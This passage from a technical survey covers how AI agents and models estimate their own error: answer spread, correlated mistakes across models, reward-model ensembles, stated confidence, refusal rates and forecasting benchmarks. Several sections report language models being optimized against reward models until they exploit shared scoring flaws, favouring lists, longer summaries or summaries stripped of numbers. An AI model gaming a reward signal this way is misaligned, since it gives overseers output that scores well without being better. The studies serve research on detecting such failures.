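In a second set of runs, some copies revised their answers without seeing the others' answers, while other copies debated. Typical disagreement rose from 0.22 to 0.43 orders of magnitude among the copies that revised alone, while debate reduced it to 0.05. Both groups became slightly more accurate, by about the same amount. An agent that used disagreement as its error estimate would therefore report about nine times as much uncertainty after revising alone as after debate, although the estimates were about equally good.

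Similarly, for four of the models, raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 increased the typical disagreement from 0.10 to 0.44 but changed the error of a team's average by at most about 1%. So the sampling spread depends heavily on a setting that the agent's developer can choose freely.

#### What happens when an agent uses the spread as its error

With r = 0.906, the variance among a model's answers to one question is 9.4% of its error variance, so their standard deviation is about 0.31 times that of the error. An agent that used the standard deviation of its answers as its error s would therefore underestimate s by a factor of about 3.3.

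In the earlier example, action A was rated 10 with a true error of 2, and action B was rated 12 with a true error of 6. If the same 9.4% applied to both actions, the agent would estimate A's error at 0.6 and B's at 1.8. A's adjusted value would then be 9.8 instead of 8.5, and B's would be 10.1 instead of 6.4, so the agent would choose B when it should choose A.

Even when the spread among answers is too small, it can be larger for worse estimates, which is why semantic entropy can predict errors. If the spread were always 3.3 times too small, an agent could learn this factor from past outcomes and multiply by it. But 0.906 describes a whole set of questions, and the factor can vary from one question to the next. When a model makes the same mistake every time, the spread is zero, and multiplying it by 3.3 still gives zero.

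The exact factor cannot be assumed to hold for other agents, because Fortuna and Bertalanič tested fairly small models, switched off extended reasoning, and asked about factual quantities. The share also depends on the questions. It was 0.887 on estimation questions from the Science Olympiad, a school competition, and 0.763 on fifteen questions about the number of objects in a container, where averaging reduced one model's error by 21.7%. Wang and colleagues' large gains on mathematics problems show that repeated answers can be much more useful when several lines of reasoning lead to the same correct answer. An agent's judgment of whether anyone needs a folder is probably closer to the estimation questions, because the model lacks a fact that further reasoning cannot supply.

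### Different models often make the same mistakes

Asking other models can help when one model repeats its own mistakes. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, the errors of single answers from two different models had a correlation of 0.591, compared with 0.906 for two answers from the same model. At a correlation of 0.591, thirty answers from thirty different models would carry about as much information as 1.65 independent answers.

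This is still a small number, but the difference matters more for estimating the error than for reducing it. If the models are about equally accurate, the disagreement between them contains 1 − 0.591, or about 41%, of the error variance, instead of 9.4%. That is enough to correct the choice between A and B:

| Error estimate | s for A | s for B | Adjusted value of A | Adjusted value of B | Choice |
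|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True error | 2 | 6 | 8.46 | 6.40 | A |
| Spread of one model's answers | 0.61 | 1.84 | 9.80 | 10.09 | B |
| Spread across models | 1.28 | 3.84 | 9.23 | 7.66 | A |

The agent in the bottom row is still overconfident about both actions. It chooses correctly because its estimate of B's error exceeds 3.03, the value above which A becomes the better choice when A's error is known.

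Other experiments have found that models share many of their errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the second leaderboard, the corresponding figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different architectures.

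These shared mistakes distort evaluations in which one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given that answer too. An agent that asks a similar model to check its estimate faces the same problem.

Kim and colleagues also studied a task closer to a value judgment, in which 20 models rated how well a person's résumé suited a job. The researchers rated a subset of the résumé and job pairs themselves and measured the models' errors against those ratings. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. This probably overstates how much the models' own errors overlap, because any mistake in the human rating counts as the same error for both models.

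#### The strongest models

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested whether more advanced models are more independent when judging which of two responses is better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Weaker open models made more errors but shared fewer of them.

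The formula for the effective number also applies to panels of models, with r as the average correlation between their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies it to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

| Answers compared | Source | Correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
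| 30 from one small model | Fortuna and Bertalanič | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| 30 from different small models | Fortuna and Bertalanič | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| 3 from GPT, Claude and Grok | Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 9 from seven model families | Kohli | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 10 from five open models, with two prompts each | Hossain and colleagues | 0.21 | 3.5 |

The tasks differ, so the rows cannot be used to rank the panels. The effective number measures how much independent information the answers contain, but it does not predict how often a majority vote will be right.

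Agreement in Kohli's panel was informative, but much less so than it would have been among independent judges. The nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 90.9% of those. On the remaining items, the majority was right about 63% of the time. If the models' errors had been independent, unanimous answers would have been right 99.99% of the time, with one error in 10,000 instead of about 900. Some of the errors may be defensible, because answers were marked against the majority opinion of 100 people, and Kohli included many items on which those people disagreed.

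Hossain and colleagues found more independence when they mixed strong and weak models. The errors of a frontier model and a small open model had an average correlation of only 0.07, and adding five open models to six frontier ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the open models were right only about 66% of the time, so when one disagreed with a frontier model, the open model was usually wrong. A frontier model that used this disagreement to estimate its own error would therefore overestimate it.

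Human preferences are harder to predict than the answers to factual questions. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety-training dataset of human preferences between responses, the average accuracy of GPT, Claude and Grok fell to 71%, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. Their majority vote matched the human label 68% of the time. People can reasonably disagree about such comparisons, so when several models differ from the human label, they may be applying a different standard rather than making a mistake. Either way, the models' agreement with one another did not show that they had predicted people's preferences correctly.

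#### Choosing models that fail differently

Picking models from different families seems like a natural way to avoid shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why it may achieve little. If each of two models wrongly accepts a share p of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is r, the share that both accept is

p² + r·p(1 − p).

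Suppose each model's error rate p is 20% and the correlation r is 0.36. Both models then accept the same 9.8% of the false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, while reducing each model's error rate to 15% at the original correlation lowers it to 6.8%. A more accurate second model can therefore reduce shared errors more than a more independent one.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true-or-false claims from five datasets. In the main comparison, they used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Errors were less correlated in pairs of models from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 versus 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower (8.9% versus 9.8%). With a second type of classifier, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families.

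Tieman and Markou looked for a better way to predict which models share errors than comparing the companies that made them. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), they collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much more a compression program could shorten two models' answers together than separately. They then removed the effect of answer length and character mix, so that the remaining measure reflects how similarly the models organise their text. Models that differed more on this measure gave the same wrong answer less often on ten unrelated benchmarks, after accounting for accuracy and for differences in the meaning of their answers. Differences in meaning alone did not predict fewer shared errors.

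Panels of five models chosen with this measure gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions under majority vote, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable panels. Tieman and Markou suggest that the improvement is small partly because there is so little diversity among current models.

### Disagreement as a warning

Disagreement between models is more useful than agreement. If two models give different answers to a question with one correct answer, at least one is wrong, but if they agree, both could still be wrong. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which describes a way to compare models on a particular application, concludes that agreement is weak evidence of correctness, while disagreement is a strong reason to check. In its example, developers tried a second model to save money, and its output on one item differed from the original model's. The difference led them to a faulty translation that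 they had already accepted.

Disagreement between models is most useful as a warning of errors that repeated sampling misses. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, measured how similar in meaning a model's answers were to one another and to other models' answers. The difference between these two measures is large when a model consistently gives one answer and other models give another. Even in the 5% of cases where the model's own answers varied least, other models disagreed more with the wrong answers than with the right ones.

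Disagreement between models improved predictions of error without requiring more answers. On every benchmark in the main comparison, two answers from each of five small models predicted error better on average than ten answers from one model. For GPT-4o, adding cross-model disagreement to the spread among the model's own repeated answers raised the AUROC on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, from 0.59 to 0.70. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it rose only from 0.53 to 0.58, which is still close to chance (0.5).

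A second model can also check an answer without writing its own. The method in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) runs the first model's answer through a second model and records how improbable each word is under the second model. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, this predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The second model did not have to be larger. When Qwen-7B checked OLMo-7B's answers, the AUROC was 0.90, while OLMo's own uncertainty was no better than chance. On trivia questions, though, the first model's own uncertainty was sometimes the better predictor.

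Disagreement between models is a poor sign of error when a question has several good answers. Hamidieh and colleagues found that it worked best for factual questions and translation, where correct answers tend to be similar, and worst for summaries, where two good answers can differ. The same problem may arise when an agent assesses a plan. One model might reject deleting some files because they could matter, while another accepts it because a backup exists. Comparing only the final ratings avoids counting different reasons as disagreement, but it can hide differences in what the models assumed about the situation.

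When two models agree, asking each the opposite question can reveal some of their shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues paired claims such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" with their opposites and asked about each separately. If both models accept both claims, both must have made a mistake, and no answer key is needed to detect it. After a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, this check exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in their written answers, depending on the dataset. It cannot expose an error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent. An agent could use the same check by asking whether deleting a folder would leave every program working and, separately, whether it would break at least one.

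Disagreement between numerical estimates sets a minimum on their error. If two models rate the same action at 12 and 4, at least one of them is off by 4 or more. If we treat the models as equally accurate and independent, a rough estimate of s is the difference between their ratings divided by the square root of two, or 5.7. If they also share some error, the true s is probably higher. If the action is B, the agent has good reason to prefer A, because 5.7 is well above 3.03. If the second model had also rated B at 12, the agent would have much less evidence about s, because the two models might share a large error.

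## What does disagreement within an ensemble of reward models measure?

Different companies built many of the models compared so far, and nobody designed them to expose one another's errors. A developer can instead train several models for the same job and control how they differ. Much of the research on such ensembles concerns reward models, which score a language model's outputs by how likely people are to prefer them. The optimizer's curse applies when developers optimize against these scores, either by having a language model write many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one (best-of-n selection) or by using reinforcement learning to train it to write high-scoring answers.

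A reward model learns from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. Training adjusts the network so that its scores r₁ and r₂ fit the Bradley–Terry model, the standard formula for such choices:

probability that people prefer answer 1 = 1/(1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)).

If answer 1 leads by one point, the probability is 73%. If it leads by two points, it is 88%.

### How the members come to differ

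The way to build a full ensemble with the least compute is to fine-tune one pretrained language model several times with different random seeds. The seed sets the order of the training comparisons and the starting weights of the layer that outputs the score. A developer can also give each member a different random sample of the comparisons (bootstrapping), or start each member from a separately pretrained language model, which takes far more compute.

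Members should agree on answers like those in the training data, because training would correct any member that fit the data badly. Their scores on other answers depend more on chance. Suppose the longer summaries in the training data are nearly always more accurate. One member may learn to score length and another accuracy, and both will fit the data. They will disagree about summaries that are long but inaccurate. Training on more comparisons of such summaries would remove the disagreement, so it reflects epistemic uncertainty, like the error s in the shrinkage formula.

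Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, showed this with 25 reward models for each task and network size, made by pretraining five language models that differed only in their random seed and fine-tuning each one five times. On summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models (3 billion parameters) were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when picking the best of 16 new summaries, two models made the same choice only 40% of the time if their pretraining differed, and 57% of the time if it was the same.

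The experiment also shows that an ensemble reveals less of the optimizer's curse when its members share the same pretraining. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its picks an average score of 2.88. Models that shared its pretraining scored the same picks 0.25 points lower, at 2.63, and models with different pretraining scored them 0.53 points lower, at 2.35. Over two tasks and three network sizes, models with the same pretraining revealed only 27% to 59% as much overrating as models with different pretraining. Even models with different pretraining probably understate the overrating, because all 25 models learned from the same human preferences.

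### Turning several scores into one

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine the members' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance, where the developer chooses λ. Suppose five members score two outputs, X and Y, and λ is 0.5.

| Output | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
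|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6, 7, 7, 7, 8 | 7 | 6 | 0.4 | 6.8 |
| Y | 1, 8, 9, 10, 12 | 8 | 1 | 14 | 1.0 |

The mean favours Y, but the other two rules favour X because of one low score. That score may reflect a real fault in Y or a fault in the ensemble member that gave it, and the five numbers don't show which.

The minimum score tends to fall as the ensemble grows. If the scores are normally distributed, it lies on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean with five members and 1.9 below with twenty. The effect of the variance penalty depends on the units of the scores. With λ = 0.05, the rule ranks Y above X (7.3 against 6.98). Doubling every member's scores would leave each member's ranking unchanged but quadruple the variances, and the rule would then rank X above Y (13.9 against 13.2). Shrinkage has neither problem, but it requires knowing the spread of true values as well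 as the error.

Coste and colleagues took the variance penalty from reinforcement learning, where researchers also train ensembles of value functions. A value function estimates the total future reward from a situation. Some programs treat disagreement among the ensemble's members as a reason to avoid an action, and others as a reason to try it, because they have more to learn there. The members can still agree on a wrong value if they all rely on the same faulty estimate of later situations.

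### Disagreement that does not affect the choice

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same number to both does not change the fit. One member might score two answers at 3 and 5 while another scores them at 8 and 10. They agree completely about the comparison but appear to disagree by five points on each answer. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of each pair's scores toward zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods by researchers at ETH Zurich, describes this step as crucial but often overlooked.

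Measurements on ten reward models show how large the effect can be. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained the ten on the same 50,000 or so comparisons with identical settings. For each test prompt, they computed the variance of the ten scores for the preferred answer, and the variance of its lead over the rejected answer. The revised version of Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan's *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) gives the averages, on a scale from 1 to 20:

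| Type of prompt | Variance of the score | Variance of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Difficult chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

If a model's errors on the two answers were independent and equally large, the variance of the lead would be 8 to 11, twice that of a single score. The actual variance is far lower, so most of the disagreement raises or lowers both scores together and doesn't affect which answer scores higher. An agent choosing between answers should use the variance of the lead.

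The ten models also shared one network, which the researchers had already trained and frozen. Each model added only its own output layer of 2,048 weights. The network turns each answer into 2,048 numbers, called features, and the output layers differ only in how they weight them. If two answers have almost the same features, all ten layers will score them almost equally, even if one answer is much better. The very low variance for reasoning could therefore mean that the models reliably identify the correct solution, or that the network hardly distinguishes correct solutions from incorrect ones. Telling these apart requires comparing the models' scores with the right answers.

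### Estimating the error with one network

Training several complete networks is expensive, so developers often use cheaper methods.

| Method | Source of the uncertainty estimate | Kind of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Separately pretrained models | Different pretraining and fine-tuning | Epistemic |
| Different fine-tuning seeds | Different fine-tuning of one pretrained model | Epistemic, but omits pretraining |
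| Several output heads | Different final layers on shared features | Epistemic, final layers only |
| Laplace approximation | Range of weights that fit the data about equally well | Epistemic, usually final layer only |
| Mean-variance model | A variance that the network predicts itself | Aleatoric |

A Laplace approximation starts from the weights that fit the data best and measures how quickly the fit worsens as they change. A weight that can change a lot without spoiling the fit is uncertain. When the score is a weighted sum of features, the simplified version in *RewardUQ* estimates the error as

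s = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = cI + Σ ddᵀ.

Here z is the feature vector of the answer, or the difference in features when comparing two answers. The sum runs over all training comparisons, and d is the difference in features between the two answers in each comparison. The constant c sets the strength of the prior assumption that the weights are small, and I is the identity matrix.

Suppose there are two features, c is 1, and the training data contain 99 comparisons of answers that differ by 1 in only the first feature. H then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For two new answers that differ by 1 in only the first feature, s is √(1/100) = 0.1. If they differ by 1 in only the second, s is 1. A single model can therefore give an estimate that is ten times larger where data are missing. But the estimate takes the features as given, so it cannot show whether the network has left out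 something important.

A mean-variance model outputs a score and a variance for each answer. A joke that half the raters love and half hate should get a large variance, which moves the predicted preference toward 50%. More ratings would make this variance more accurate but would not shrink it, so it is aleatoric and cannot replace s. For an unfamiliar answer, the variance is also in doubt, because it comes from the same network as the score.

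An ensemble can separate the two kinds of uncertainty with the formula given earlier, which counts only the disagreement between members as epistemic.

### Experiments with reward-model ensembles

In the most direct early test, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022), an ensemble's disagreement only weakly predicted its error. Gleave and Irving fine-tuned ensembles of up to 42 members from a single pretrained language model. Each member had a new output layer and, in most runs, its own sample of comparisons between summaries. To calculate the errors exactly, they trained another reward model on all the human data and treated its probabilities as the truth. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. By their calculation, disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error.

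The ensemble's average probabilities were well calibrated even though disagreement among its members did not pick out the errors. Gleave and Irving also trained a model on 4,096 comparisons chosen by disagreement, and it was no more accurate than one trained on a random selection. They suspected that shared pretraining had made the members too similar. Part of the improvement from 3 to 42 members may come from measuring the variance more precisely, since a variance computed from three scores is very noisy.

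Coste and colleagues were more successful. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters to label the data for ensembles of five much smaller models. In one version they flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among raters. They then used the ensembles to select the best of up to 12,500 answers. The ensembles improved the final result over the average single model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, selecting from more answers by the mean score eventually made the results worse, but selecting by the minimum score or with a variance penalty did not.

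Optimization also increased disagreement. The variance within the ensemble grew about 2.5-fold while Coste and colleagues trained a language model to maximize the mean score under noisy labels, but only about 20% when they added a variance penalty. In reinforcement learning, however, neither cautious rule fully prevented the decline in true quality without a second penalty that kept the language model close to its starting point. With an ensemble, this penalty could be a twentieth of the size needed with a single reward model.

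Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences and measured how often a larger reward model scored the selected answer above one from the original language model. When the largest reward models picked the best of 64 summaries, this win rate was 85.3% for a single model, 87.3% for five models with different fine-tuning seeds and 90.0% for five with different pretraining. Because the larger reward model was trained on the same preferences, they also used PaLM 2, a separate language model, as a judge. Both kinds of ensemble again did better than single models, though in best-of-n selection the advantage of different pretraining was clear only for summaries.

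The 87.3% and 90.0% come from ensembles that used the plain mean, which ignores disagreement, so these gains are not evidence that disagreement is a good error estimate. With different pretraining, subtracting the standard deviation from the mean gave 89.5%, and taking the minimum gave 88.3%. These cautious rules did slightly better than the mean only with the smallest models. Most of the benefit therefore came from averaging out the members' individual errors.

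Later results suggest that disagreement can still be useful if a developer applies it differently. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee and colleagues centre each score and divide it by its variance. When s is much greater than t, this resembles shrinkage, because the weight t²/(t² + s²) is close to t²/s². They trained language models with a 20-member ensemble and counted how often a separate reward model scored the result below the original model. When they allowed the largest changes to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this happened 64% of the time without correction, 62% with a variance penalty (λ = 0.1) and 5% with division by the variance. With a smaller model, Pythia, the figures were 38%, 37% and 25%. The method's theory assumes that the ensemble's scores centre on the true value, and therefore that its members share no bias.

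#### A current comparison

*RewardUQ* compares four methods on recent Qwen networks: 20 output heads on a frozen network, a Laplace approximation for the final layer, eight sets of LoRA adapters, which make small adjustments to all layers, and dropout, which repeatedly switches off random parts of one network. The researchers trained them on three preference datasets and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs. They put a range around each score and called a verdict confident if the ranges for the two answers did not overlap. They ranked methods higher for being confident more often when right than when wrong, which is a form of discrimination, and also gave some weight to accuracy.

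The Laplace approximation ranked first in most settings, but output heads beat it on one dataset. The starting network mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that rely on frozen features did much better when the starting network had already been trained on about 26 million preference comparisons than when it was a general-purpose language model. Making the network larger helped less and less, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

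For the two networks examined most closely, the predicted preferences had an ECE below 0.1, and the calibration error of the ranges was below 0.01. Wide ranges make the second figure easier to achieve, because the measure penalizes a range only if the observed frequency falls outside it. A range from 0 to 100% would score perfectly. The researchers also chose how wide to make the ranges, multiplying the raw uncertainty by 2 for output heads and dropout but by 0.5 for the Laplace approximation, so a raw value of 1 does not mean the same size of error in each method. They did not test how the methods perform when a developer optimizes against the scores.

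### Why all the members can be wrong

Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models measures how much the score depends on whatever the developer varied, such as the seed or the data sample. Like the spread of repeated answers, it doesn't measure the errors the models share because of what stayed the same.

Shared errors are hardest to remove when they come from the preference data. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries, and whose system learned to copy the opening sentences of each article. The project's researchers blamed time pressure, which led raters to prefer copied text as a quick sign of accuracy. Bootstrapping would not help, because every random sample of those comparisons would contain the same preference. Members that share pretraining also start with the same features, so they may all miss the same distinction. Even separately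 pretrained members can generalize beyond their data in the same way if they share an architecture, much as language models from different companies make some of the same mistakes.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that even with their most diverse ensembles, training moved the language model toward outputs that the members misjudged in the same direction. When they trained a model to write helpful answers, the share formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length when the training rewarded quality. When it rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, because a summary with little information contains few mistakes.

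The evidence is weaker for lists than for the other errors. Only three of the five members produced the tendency towards lists when used alone, and the ensemble in this test took the mean score, so a more cautious rule might have prevented it. But if all five members give an answer the same inflated score, the mean and the minimum are equal, the variance is zero, and no combination rule can help. The experiments by Coste and colleagues largely excluded this problem because their labels came from the model that defined the true values and the errors they added were random, so there was no systematic human bias for the members to learn.

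An error estimate can improve a choice even if it misses some errors. In the earlier choice between actions A and B, an agent that knows A's error chooses correctly once its estimate of B's error exceeds 3.03, about half the true value. Disagreement therefore needs to reflect only about a quarter of B's error variance. This is a modest requirement for an ordinary bad estimate, but it isn't met when every member overrates an answer by the same amount.

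The other reply is to make the members more different. Gleave and Irving suggest that several smaller pretrained models may be better for estimating uncertainty than one large one. Results from Eisenstein and colleagues indicate that this need not reduce accuracy much. Five separately pretrained models of 770 million parameters each (3.9 billion in total) had a win rate of 85.0% on summaries, compared with 85.3% for a single model of 3 billion. On helpful answers, the win rates were 79.2% for the five smaller models and 77.9% for the single model.

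## Can a language model state how unsure it is?

Repeated answers and ensembles reveal only the errors that vary from one answer or model to the next. A language model's stated confidence can also reflect errors that don't vary. For example, a model that gives the same wrong answer thirty times could state each time that it is only 40% sure. If such statements were accurate, one of them would be more informative than the thirty answers.

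### Four ways to get a confidence

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, meaning a word or word fragment, and the simplest method uses these probabilities as the model's confidence. On a multiple-choice question, the model's confidence in option B is the probability it gives the letter B. Longer answers are harder. If an answer has twenty tokens with a probability of 95% each, the whole answer has a probability of only 36%, even if the only doubt is about how to phrase it. Many companies also don't share these probabilities with outsiders.

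Asking the model a separate question avoids the problem of phrasing. A developer shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true, and compares the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False". If these are 60% and 20%, the model's confidence, which researchers call P(True), is 60/(60 + 20) = 75%.

The developer can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This method, called verbalized confidence, needs only one response and works with any model. But the model generates the percentage as text, like the rest of the response, and ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) caution in *ConfidenceBench* that it may partly reflect the wording of the request.

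These three methods give the probability that a claim is right. That suits a claim such as "the capital is Paris", but not a value estimate, because the chance that an action is worth exactly 12 is practically zero. The model can instead write an interval, such as "between 2 and 22, with 90% confidence", which is the closest thing to a direct statement of s. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so this one implies that s is 20/3.29, or 6.1.

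The wording of the request matters here too. To get s, the request must be for how far the agent's estimate of the average result could be off, not how far the result itself could vary. For the earlier bet on a fair coin, a good 90% interval for the payout runs from 0 to 20, even though the agent's s is zero.

### Early findings

Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that the token probabilities of large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. Calibration improved with model size. P(True), the probability a model assigns to its answer being correct, was also a useful measure of confidence in the models' own written answers. Good calibration is not surprising in a pretrained model, because pretraining rewards accurate probabilities for the next token of existing text.

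Post-training teaches a model to follow instructions and write answers that people prefer, and it usually rewards the answer rather than the probability. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained on human preferences was less well calibrated, though rescaling its probabilities with a single constant mostly fixed this. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) reported that written percentages from ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude were usually better calibrated than token probabilities, often halving the calibration error. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2024) found that written percentages were still mostly too high, although more capable models did better.

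Post-training can also raise the confidence percentages a model states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) reports that the pretrained version of Llama-3.1-8B stated an average confidence of 19% to 52%, depending on the test, while the post-trained version averaged 88%.

Small open models that reason at length before answering also tend to state high confidence. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses to each training question from three such models, including Qwen3-8B. The models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of the responses, and they also gave high values to wrong answers.

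### Percentages from larger models

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each answered 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions three times and gave a percentage with each answer. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts that a model had no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

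Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score a random guesser would get by always stating 25%. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and nearly all the percentages it stated were either near 25% or between 80% and 100%. ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated, but this conclusion depends on its tie with Claude Opus 4.6.

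Both leaders narrowly beat the human tester, a single volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, who scored 0.105. However, the Brier score depends on how many answers are right as well as on how good the stated confidence is. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, it would have scored 0.143, so varying its confidence improved its score by 28%. The volunteer answered 70.5% correctly and would have scored 0.208 by stating that figure every time, so varying the confidence improved the volunteer's score by about half. By this measure, the volunteer's confidence was considerably more informative than Gemini's.

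More reasoning seemed to help, but only up to the standard setting. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, then was slightly worse at high effort, at 0.121. Some of the improvement may come from more accurate answers.

On the unknowable questions, strong models tended to state 25% confidence and were right more often than that. They can evidently detect missing information when the question makes it obvious. Flash-Lite was overconfident mostly on the spatial and book questions, which look answerable. An agent's question about whether anyone needs a folder also looks answerable.

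OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since this test, so its scores do not describe the best models available now.

### Confidence that ignores the answer

If an agent's confidence reflects only how hard a situation is, it does not show which of two estimates for that situation is less reliable, even if it does well on the usual measures. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) show this in *Calibration Is Not Enough* by simulating 100,000 questions of random difficulty, with ten answers to each. One confidence estimator ignored the answer and reported the chance of success on the question. It had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, although it gave right and wrong answers to the same question the same confidence.

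Such an estimator could warn an agent that its situation is difficult. But it would assign the same s to actions A and B, so shrinkage would not change their ranking.

Xia and colleagues also tested ten estimation methods on 11 real models, including token probabilities, P(True) and written percentages. Most methods correctly gave similar confidence when only the wording of the prompt or answer changed, but they also struggled to distinguish answers with different meanings. A developer can run this check without an answer key by sampling several answers to the same question and seeing whether confidence changes with meaning.

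### Declining to answer

A model can also express uncertainty by saying that it does not know. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, measures this with 6,000 factual questions and penalizes guessing more than admitting ignorance. It also reports a "hallucination rate". *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, defines this rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct, including refusals.

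The rates for leading models differ greatly. The October figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figures come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Date | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | October 2026 | 50% |
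| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum effort | November 2026 | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | November 2026 | 59% |

Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly. It guessed on 11% of the remaining 42%, so about 5% of its responses were wrong and 37% were refusals. When it answered, it was right 93% of the time. A model with the same number of correct answers but a guessing rate of 50% would be right only 73% of the time when it answered.

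A model can have a high rate even if it has information about its own reliability, because the rate also depends on how sure the model has to be before it answers, which training can change. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51%, compared with 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without a loss of accuracy. A refusal also gives an agent no value of s to put into the formula.

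### Forecasting events

Forecasting tests a model's probabilities on questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so the model cannot recall the answers. The forecasting site Metaculus runs a regular contest between professional human forecasters and bots, which are programs built around language models. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Individual professionals still took the top four places when the site ranked people and bots together.

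Results on another benchmark, ForecastBench, are similar. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025, GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, had reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the gap had probably closed.

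This is strong evidence that systems built on language models can produce good probabilities, but the contest measures the best complete systems rather than the probability a single model states. The choice of bots mattered a great deal, because a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

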